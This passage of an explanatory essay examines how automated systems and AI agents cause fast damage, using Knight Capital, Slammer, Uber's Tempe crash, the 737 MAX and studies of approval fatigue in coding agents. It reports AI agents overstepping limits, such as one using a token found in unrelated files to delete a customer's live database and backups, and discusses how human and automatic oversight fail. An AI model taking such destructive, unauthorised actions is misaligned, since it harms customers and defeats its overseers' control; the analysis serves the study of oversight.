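| The agent meets an obstacle | 1 in 10 tasks | Customer |
| It responds with a deletion | 1 in 1,000 | Model developer, toolmaker |
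| The deletion is aimed at live data by mistake | 1 in 10 | Model developer, customer |
| A credential within reach allows it | 1 in 5 | Customer, host |
| The host deletes at once, with no undo | 1 in 2 | Host |

Multiplied together, these probabilities give one disaster per million tasks. A small company that gives its agent 50 tasks a day would have one about every 55 years on average. If all the customers of a popular coding tool together give it a million tasks a day, an average of one customer a day would lose a database.

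This arithmetic is no basis for assigning blame, since halving any of the five chances halves the total, but it does show why customers are badly placed to judge the risk. A founder can run an agent for years without trouble and reasonably conclude that it is safe, while the toolmaker and the model developer have enough customers to see disasters regularly. That is a good reason to expect more of these vendors than a warning in the documentation. Railway was also in the best position to act, because one change to its deletion command protected every customer at once, including those with careless employees and no AI. Who should pay for PocketOS's losses that weekend is a separate question, and Crane has said he contacted lawyers.

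### What a careless person could have done with the same token

If a trainee at PocketOS had found the token and sent the same request, Railway would have deleted the volume and its backups just as quickly. Amazon's defence is sound to that extent, because wide permissions and instant deletion are dangerous whether a person or an AI agent uses them.

But a trainee would probably not have sent that request. Someone who can't log in to a test system usually asks a colleague, and a trainee who did decide to delete the volume would most likely have used Railway's website, which required confirmation and allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway had built most of its protections into the screens that people click through. It would be odd for a person to go to the trouble of searching unrelated files for a token and writing a raw request to the server over a login error, but for an agent this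 is hardly more work than any other step.

Abdelwahab also thinks a person knows what is at stake in a live system and stops to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to carry on and may do more damage trying to repair the first error. He works for a company with an interest in the answer. Agents also don't always carry on after a mistake. After deleting the 48,218 files, Claude Code told its user to stop and read what it had done.

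Gizmodo accepts Amazon's point that a person could have made Kiro's mistake, but objects that no person did. One outage can't show whether agents make destructive mistakes more often than engineers. Amazon would have to compare the number of such mistakes per thousand changes for people and agents with the same permissions doing similar work. Amazon has enough engineers and agents to try this, but it has given no such figure in its public replies.

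Even if AI agents and people made these mistakes at the same rate, the mistakes would be distributed differently. A trainee who wipes a database will be nervous about deletions for years, and so will their coworkers. Claude Opus 4.6 did not learn anything from the PocketOS incident. The same model was working for other companies that afternoon, and any of them with a similar login error and a similar token within the agent's reach was as likely to lose a database as before.

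## How speed turns an error into large damage

The damage from a silent failure like MiDAS depends on how many wrong decisions the system makes each day and how many days it runs. The same reasoning works for many failures that last only minutes:

damage = rate of harm × time to stop

The *time to stop* runs from the start of a failure until its damage ends. People have to notice the failure, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and then the action has to take effect.

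Suppose a shop's refund program starts paying every refund twice, which costs $600 a minute. Staff need 10 minutes to notice, 20 to find the cause, 5 to agree on what to do and 2 to switch the program off. Payments already on their way to the bank continue for another 3 minutes. Over those 40 minutes, the shop loses $24,000. If the staff had switched the program off before looking for the cause, they would have halved the loss to $12,000, although some customers would have waited longer for their money.

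Scharre (2016) gave an early statement of this idea in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He defined a system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do, if it failed, before a person could correct it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. A weapon's damage potential also depends on how fast it fires, how far it can travel and how much ammunition it carries.

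A weapon's ammunition limits the damage it can do by mistake. A missile that can strike only one target can make only one mistake, while a drone with several missiles can repeat its mistake until it runs out. Scharre also warned militaries to add up the potential damage across every copy in use, because a common-cause failure could make many copies fail at once. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the system uses machine learning, so it applies equally to a thousand copies of an AI agent.

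### Three ways damage grows

The simple formula fits a failure that does the same amount of harm every minute. Other failures need different formulas. In the table, T is the time to stop.

| Pattern | Damage | Effect of stopping in half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Steady accumulation at rate r | r × T | Halves the damage |
| One irreversible action with loss L | L, however short T is | None |
| Growth from a starting size D₀ that doubles every d seconds | D₀ × 2^(T/d), until nothing is left to damage | Can prevent nearly all of it |

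Losses from the faulty refund program build up steadily, but erasing the only copy of a file is irreversible and causes the whole loss at once, before anyone can react. The owner can only make the erasure less likely beforehand or reduce the loss by keeping another copy. This is one reason to be cautious about emergency controls for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not be effective for them.

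Growth by doubling is the least intuitive pattern. An unusually well-measured example is Slammer, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another). Slammer was an attack rather than an accident, but the arithmetic is the same for anything that multiplies. Trading programs that react to one another can also feed this kind of growth, as they did in the Flash Crash of May 2010.

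The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that pace, one infected computer would become about 133 after one minute and about 17,800 after two. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic was using up network capacity. Even so, the worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

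The number of computers infected by Code Red, an earlier worm, doubled about every 37 minutes, so it would have roughly tripled if administrators had taken an hour to respond. Code Red had to contact a computer and wait for a reply before it could go further, whereas Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and needed no reply. Many sites reacted quickly and began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every computer it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

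Slammer's traffic alone was enough to disrupt cash machines and flights, although the worm carried no instructions to destroy anything. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) reports that it also knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. People had a much better chance of preventing this damage in the months before the attack. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the public heard about the flaw.

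### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It was ordinary automation that followed programmed rules. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure back nine years:

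1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders without knowing when to stop.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the old code at the same time.
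4. In late July, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the flag still meant "use Power Peg".

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, some early orders caused Knight's system to send emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these warnings before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

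When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth sent a continuous stream of orders for each customer order it received. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customer orders were complete, but it did not pass this to the router. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is about 1,500 trades a second, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order.

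Senior staff saw when the market opened that unwanted shares were piling up in one of Knight's accounts. They could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that could stop the orders. At the average pace of the next 45 minutes, the account would have passed that limit in about a second.

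While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Its mistaken diagnosis used up time and also increased the rate of harm, because those servers had been working thanks to the new code. Without it, the flag activated Power Peg on them as well. The SEC does not say when Knight removed the code or how many of the trades the removal caused. Undoing a recent change is still a sensible first response to a sudden fault, and restoring earlier code eventually ended Microsoft's outage in November 2026.

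### When Knight actually lost the money

By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight could have closed these positions at little cost if prices had stayed where they were.

Knight Capital's own trading had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading, and the price moved by over 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). Knight had bought at prices that its own orders had pushed up, and then had to sell without those orders supporting the price.

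Knight Capital Group's annual report for 2012 (*Form 10-K*) puts the loss from trading out of these positions at about $457.6 million. The firm had first estimated $440 million, and WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* gives a total cost of $461.1 million. Over 45 minutes, each of these figures works out to about $10 million a minute, the rate given at the start of *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012).

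That average shows the scale, but Knight probably lost much less in the first minutes than in the last. In a simple model, Knight buys at a steady pace, every purchase raises the price by the same amount, and the price falls all the way back before Knight sells. Doubling the time then doubles both the number of shares and the average overpayment per share, so the loss grows with the square of the time. In this model, Knight would have lost about $6 million if it had stopped after five minutes, compared with about $50 million at a constant $10 million a minute.

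The harm continued after the router stopped. Advanced Trading, citing newspaper reports, put the remaining position at about $4.6 billion at the end of the day, which was too large for Knight to open the next morning under capital rules. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, attributes the loss to the rush to sell. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that stopping the source of a failure may not undo its earlier consequences.

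Exchanges could in principle have canceled Knight's trades. They let the trades stand, according to the brokerage Themis Trading, but a year later they planned to cancel many of the mistaken options trades that a Goldman Sachs program had made. Knight needed a $400 million rescue that gave the new investors 73% of the firm. It also paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

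### What "too fast to follow" can mean

The claim that Knight's computers were too fast for people to follow can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which of them is true.

A failure may be over before a person can react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 incidents involving AI agents and found 60 in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. Some of those agents acted faster than anyone could respond, while others simply did not pause for approval, so speed alone explains less than 9% of the 695 incidents. In 42 incidents, somebody recognised the problem but an attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed, which a quicker supervisor would not have fixed.

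Agents may also take too many actions for people to read, even if each action is slow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives the example of an incident that sets off 5,000 automatic warnings at a company whose staff can review about 50 records of agents' work a week. If each warning concerns a different record, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear. Automatic monitors can block some bad actions, but they generally block one action at a time, and the agent can keep looking for another way. Staff may do better to read a random sample, as Michigan's examiners could have done with MiDAS's findings.

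In other cases, people can see that something is wrong but don't understand it in time. Scharre writes that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 could see temperatures and pressures rising but had to guess why. They took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

The failure at Knight was like the one at Three Mile Island. Staff knew from the start that something was wrong, and 45 minutes was plenty of time to react. Nobody could have read 4 million trades, but the growing total in one account was enough to show the problem. Staff didn't know the cause, and the router stayed connected to the market while they looked for it.

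Knight's technology staff could have disconnected the router without knowing why it was malfunctioning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides an intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but notes that people can act before they have a complete explanation. In hindsight, disconnecting the router at 9:35 would have saved most of the money. The decision was harder at the time, because the router carried at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares and disconnecting it would have let down customers. Knight also had no procedure for when its staff should disconnect it.

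### Would the same error have mattered at human speed?

Suppose the same mistake happened in an office where clerks place orders by telephone. A clerk working from an old instruction sheet keeps buying after a customer's order is complete. If she places an order every ten seconds, she makes 270 unwanted trades in 45 minutes. At Knight's average loss of about $115 per trade, those trades would cost about $31,000. The real figure would probably be lower, since 270 small trades would barely move the price. This supports the SEC's view that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

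An error can also be large because each action is large. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion, according to the British regulator, the FCA (2024). Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader noticed and cancelled the order about ten minutes later, the law firm Linklaters reports, but the program had already sold $1.4 billion.

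Citigroup's program was therefore selling about $140 million of shares a minute, while Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Citigroup's includes all sales and Knight's includes only what was left after purchases and sales of the same stock cancelled out. Still, a slow program with an enormous order did roughly as much unwanted trading per minute as a fast program with tiny orders. Citigroup's total was much smaller because the trader recognised the mistake sooner, and because spreading the sale over the day left more than 99% of the $189 billion unsold.

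Speed usually multiplies the damage from an error rather than causing the error. The missing code would have made Knight's eighth server fail at any speed, and a much slower system, such as MiDAS, can do great damage if nobody stops it for long enough. Speed can also make a failure take longer to stop. Knight's monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate reports just when staff needed it. With growth like Slammer's, a shorter doubling time can leave people no chance to step in.

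### When speed prevents harm

A fast automatic reaction can also shorten the time to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road when a child steps out 25 metres ahead. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking covers 21 metres in that time and hits the child at about 40 km/h. An automatic system that starts braking after 0.3 seconds stops the car almost nine metres short of the child. Scharre makes a similar case for automatic defences against mass missile and rocket attacks, which could easily overwhelm human operators.

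A system that acts automatically will sometimes react when there is no danger, so the harm done by false alarms matters. A car that brakes for a shadow jolts its passengers and may cause a collision from behind. Blocking the Slammer worm's traffic disrupted very little because the worm used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

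A false alarm in automatic braking can do only limited damage, because the brakes can do nothing more once the car has stopped. Knight's router had no such limit, because it could keep buying for as long as it stayed connected and the exchanges accepted its orders.

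## Whether a human supervisor can step in in time

Many operators put a person in charge of an automated system and expect that person to stop it if it goes wrong. Their case for relying on a supervisor has six premises:

1. The supervisor is watching when the failure begins.
2. They notice it.
3. They understand it well enough to choose a response.
4. Enough time is left to prevent most of the damage.
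5. They have a working way to stop or correct the system.
6. They use it correctly.

All six have to be true, so small weaknesses add up quickly. If each one holds nine times in ten when those above it hold, the supervisor succeeds with probability

0.9^6 = 0.53

or about half the time. Making any one of them certain raises the figure only to 59%. Knight's engineers were watching, noticed the problem at once and had 45 minutes, but they misunderstood the cause and made the failure worse.

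### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a long shift. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer moved two steps at once, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

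Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) that automating a process can add to its human operator's problems instead of removing them. Citing Mackworth, she concludes that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens (quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation*, 2020).

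The half-hour limit is probably too strict for many real jobs, because Mackworth's task was duller than driving and a double step is harder to see than a person in the road. But his volunteers had something to find every two or three minutes. If engineers reduce a system's failures from one an hour to one every 1,000 hours, its supervisor may work full-time for six months before seeing one.

Bainbridge's argument also applies to understanding a failure and responding correctly. Someone who runs a plant by hand practises all day and knows what the plant has been doing. Once a computer runs it, the same person gets little practice and has to take over when something unusual has happened and the job is hardest. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency rarely allows time for that.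 A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems Bainbridge described remained.

### How long drivers take to regain control

The best measurements of how fast people can step in come from studies of automated driving. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. Then an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer.

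*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car, with 4,556 participants in total. The average was 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 76 metres in that time.

Drivers' average response times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show that they couldn't have responded faster. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time available. In urgent situations, they took 2.25 seconds on average.

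Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, in experiments that tested its effect directly. Drivers who had already taken over once were about a second faster the next time. Many of the volunteers had practised minutes earlier, so real drivers may be slower than the averages. An alert saved a little over half a second. A separate analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that alerts had a much larger effect, cutting the time by 64.7%.

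The slowest drivers matter more than the average one. Suppose drivers take 2.7 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and their times follow a log-normal distribution. This distribution is common for reaction times and has a long tail of slow responses. If a car gives seven seconds' warning, about 1.8% of drivers will respond too late. A fleet that makes 1,000 urgent requests a day would get about 18 late responses, even though the average driver has more than four seconds to spare.

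These numbers are only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data can't predict crashes, because crashes may depend on extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Some experiments also excluded people who never responded from the average, which makes drivers look faster than they are. A fast response can also be a bad one, as when a startled driver swerves into another car.

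### Tempe, Arizona, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US transport accident board published its investigation as the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its timeline combines the car's data with video of the operator:

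| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her about 107 metres ahead and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one | Looking down |
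| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, can no longer steer around her, and begins a one-second delay before braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |
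| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. But the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it ruled out hard braking because braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision, and its design did not allow it to brake hard only to reduce the force of impact.

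By a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build pressure, steady hard braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car to under 30 km/h, and Herzberg might have survived.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. In a later test, a police officer driving slowly at the same spot could see a person in similar clothes from 194 metres away, a distance the car would have covered in nearly ten seconds at its speed in the crash. Ten seconds is a high estimate because the officer knew what to look for, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

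The NTSB also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency, a predictable result of watching a system that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had two people in each car until late 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. It recorded video of its operators but checked it infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

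The driver had shown earlier in the trip that she could take over. When the system sounded an alert that it was switching itself off, she had control of the car within three seconds. In the crash, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car and a top speed of 40 km/h. It removed the braking delay and changed the software to keep the record of an object's movement when the object's classification changed. It also left on Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which it had previously disabled in self-driving mode. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. In the other three, the car hit Herzberg at under 16 km/h.

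### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners showed that even alert professionals may not understand a failure in time. Airline pilots are far better trained than Uber's operators, and two of them watch the same aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automated function called MCAS, which did not use machine learning. It moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted by mistake, pilots would start to correct the movement within about three seconds. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow an existing procedure and switch off the motor that moved the tail.

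On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor sent false readings to MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The captain's control column had been shaking since take-off to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Then MCAS began pushing the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know what was causing this. Indonesian investigators found that this crew and the one that flew the same aircraft the previous day each took about eight seconds to respond to the first activation.

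Those extra seconds did not cause the crash. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times, but MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction. He then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had several minutes to reach the two switches that would have stopped MCAS, but no warning directed them to those switches, and several drew their attention to other problems.

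After the crash, Boeing told pilots which switches to use. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019 to turn off the motor that moved the tail, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand wheel. They turned the motor on again, apparently to help them move it, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. US investigators argued that the crew could have recovered if they had reduced engine power and followed the procedures correctly. That may be right, but the crew had to do this minutes after take-off, with a shaking control column and conflicting instruments.

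Boeing had some evidence that its assumption was optimistic. A US congressional investigation found that in a 2012 simulator session, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and the pilot considered the result catastrophic.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. Most of these changes make the automation less dangerous when pilots are slow, which seems wiser than expecting them to be faster. US investigators also recommended that manufacturers test how pilots respond to a failure when all its alarms go off at once, instead of assuming they will respond correctly to a single symptom.

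### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Pilots can check what the automation is doing against their instruments and the view outside. The crew of a Patriot, an American air-defence system, may know almost nothing about an approaching object except what the system shows them. Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them using programmed rules, without machine learning. In automatic mode, it can launch missiles by itself.

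On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile that homes in on radar. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The jet's identification equipment was not working, and the battery lacked communications that would have given it a wider picture of the sky. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and that their training had paid too little attention to recognising false alarms.

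On 2 April, another false missile track led the system to shoot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. By later accounts, a commander ordered the launchers made ready without intending them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This would make sense during a heavy missile attack, when people can't assess every target. Patriot had also done well against the missiles it was built for, with eight successes and one probable success in nine engagements. But in this war, friendly aircraft sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

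The ratio of friendly flights to missiles affects how far an operator can trust an alarm. Suppose a system recognises every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. With 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, it raises four false alarms for every real one, so 80% of its alarms are false. If missiles and friendly flights are equally common, only about one alarm in 1,000 is false. An operator trained to trust the system under those conditions would be wrong about four out of five alarms at the 4,000-to-1 ratio.

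The board recommended better ways to identify friendly aircraft and more operator control, which would require new displays, software and training. More control would help only if operators had independent information to judge with. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the response to the shootdowns, later argued that crews still spent too much of their training on routine drills and too little on learning when the system might be wrong.

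### When people did rescue a failing system

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began to send false readings. The flight computers had a filter for such errors, but it failed when two false spikes arrived about 1.2 seconds apart. The computers then pitched the nose down so sharply that people not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling.

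The captain pulled back on his control stick. The aircraft did not respond for a moment, but he then levelled it off after it had lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it dived again, by 400 feet. The crew also received false warnings that they were flying both too slowly and too fast. They landed at the nearest suitable airport about 50 minutes after the first dive. Of the 315 people on board, 119 were injured, some seriously, but everyone survived.

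The pilots could not prevent the initial injuries, because people hit the ceiling before anyone could react. They did prevent a crash, partly because the aircraft was high enough to lose 650 feet safely, while Lion Air's was only a few thousand feet above the sea. It also helped that the false commands were brief and that the controls worked afterwards.

Most importantly, the Qantas crew did not need to know what had gone wrong, which took investigators three years to explain fully. Holding the aircraft level and landing soon was right whatever the cause. The Lion Air crew, by contrast, had to diagnose the specific problem to know which switches would stop the repeated dives.

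The problem could be diagnosed in flight. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash had the same faulty sensor and the same MCAS activations, but they used the switches after several minutes and flew on to Jakarta. News reports credited a third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit, with working out the problem. Someone who isn't busy holding the nose up can think about why it keeps dropping. But the crew's report left out important details, including their use of the switches, so the next crew could not learn from their experience.

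Successful interventions get much less attention than crashes, so these cases can't show how often supervisors succeed. If the Tempe operator had looked up five seconds earlier and braked, few people outside Uber would have heard of the incident.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before an action and do nothing until they get an answer. This seems much better than the arrangement in Tempe, because the user has unlimited time and a working way to stop the action. But the user still has to understand what the action would do and notice that it is dangerous.

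Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

The same article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, much like the decline Mackworth measured.

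Anthropic's auto mode, an automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding their review would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with the automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had no files of their own to lose. Real users might be more careful, but they might face many more requests.

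Developers' own accounts suggest that the problem also occurs outside test environments. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Careful code review does little to protect against a command that deletes a database, because the deletion may leave no trace in the code.

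Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and get more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey's sample was not representative, and people may misreport their habits.

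Some requests are hard to judge even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request lacked information users needed to judge it, as when an agent asks to run a script called setup.py. The name looks routine, but the user would have to read the script to learn what it does.

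People don't always approve so readily. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

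The two tasks were very different. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, and everyday actions are easier to understand than shell commands. Anthropic's testers reviewed a long series of requests that were harmless except for one dangerous command, and they did not know to look for it. Agents' users are usually in a situation closer to that of the testers.

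Asking people for approval less often evidently doesn't guarantee that they pay closer attention to each request. Yan had one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Their requests fell from 18 to about 11, but they let through about 60% of the excessive actions, more than the people who judged every action. Participants approved most of these 148 actions when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

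The content of a request may matter more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, but a plan also lets users compare what the agent is trying to do with what they wanted. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems show whether an action is reversible. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since the user may be tired.

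### Interrupting an agent that is already working

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions and watch the agent's work instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and in more than 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop.

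Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and it is fair evidence that experienced users still pay attention. But the measure counts only the interruptions that happened. Judging the supervision also requires knowing how many turns users should have interrupted and whether they acted before the damage.

Most interruptions have little to do with emergencies. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting works well for these problems because a user who sees an agent building the wrong feature can stop it after two minutes and lose two minutes' work instead of ten.

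Human supervision works badly against a single destructive command. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is long enough to notice that an agent has misunderstood the task, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. The longest turns can outlast a supervisor's attention. Bainbridge thought a person could keep watching for half an hour, but by January 2026, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes.

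An agent can do some of the supervisor's work by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than its users interrupt it. But an agent asks only if it detects some uncertainty. The agent that deleted 48,218 files treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so it had no apparent reason to ask, and its user had less than two minutes to notice the mistake himself.

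## Price crashes produced by trading programs reacting to one another

The user of a coding agent can usually stop the damage by stopping the agent. That may not work when several systems with different owners cause a failure together, because each owner can see and switch off only their own system.

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. Both seemed to use pricing programs. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own a copy and planned to buy one from the first if anybody ordered it. Together, the rules raised the price by about 27% a day, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52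 days. The price reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed and lowered it.

This could happen without a coding mistake in either program, and either rule would have worked well enough if the other seller had set prices by hand. The loop was so slow that a person could easily have broken it on any day for weeks.

The retries and automatic rerouting that kept online services down formed similar loops, but AWS owned the parts of its loop and its engineers could turn one off. In a financial market, the parts are trading programs that belong to competitors who keep their rules secret.

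### A selling loop with numbers

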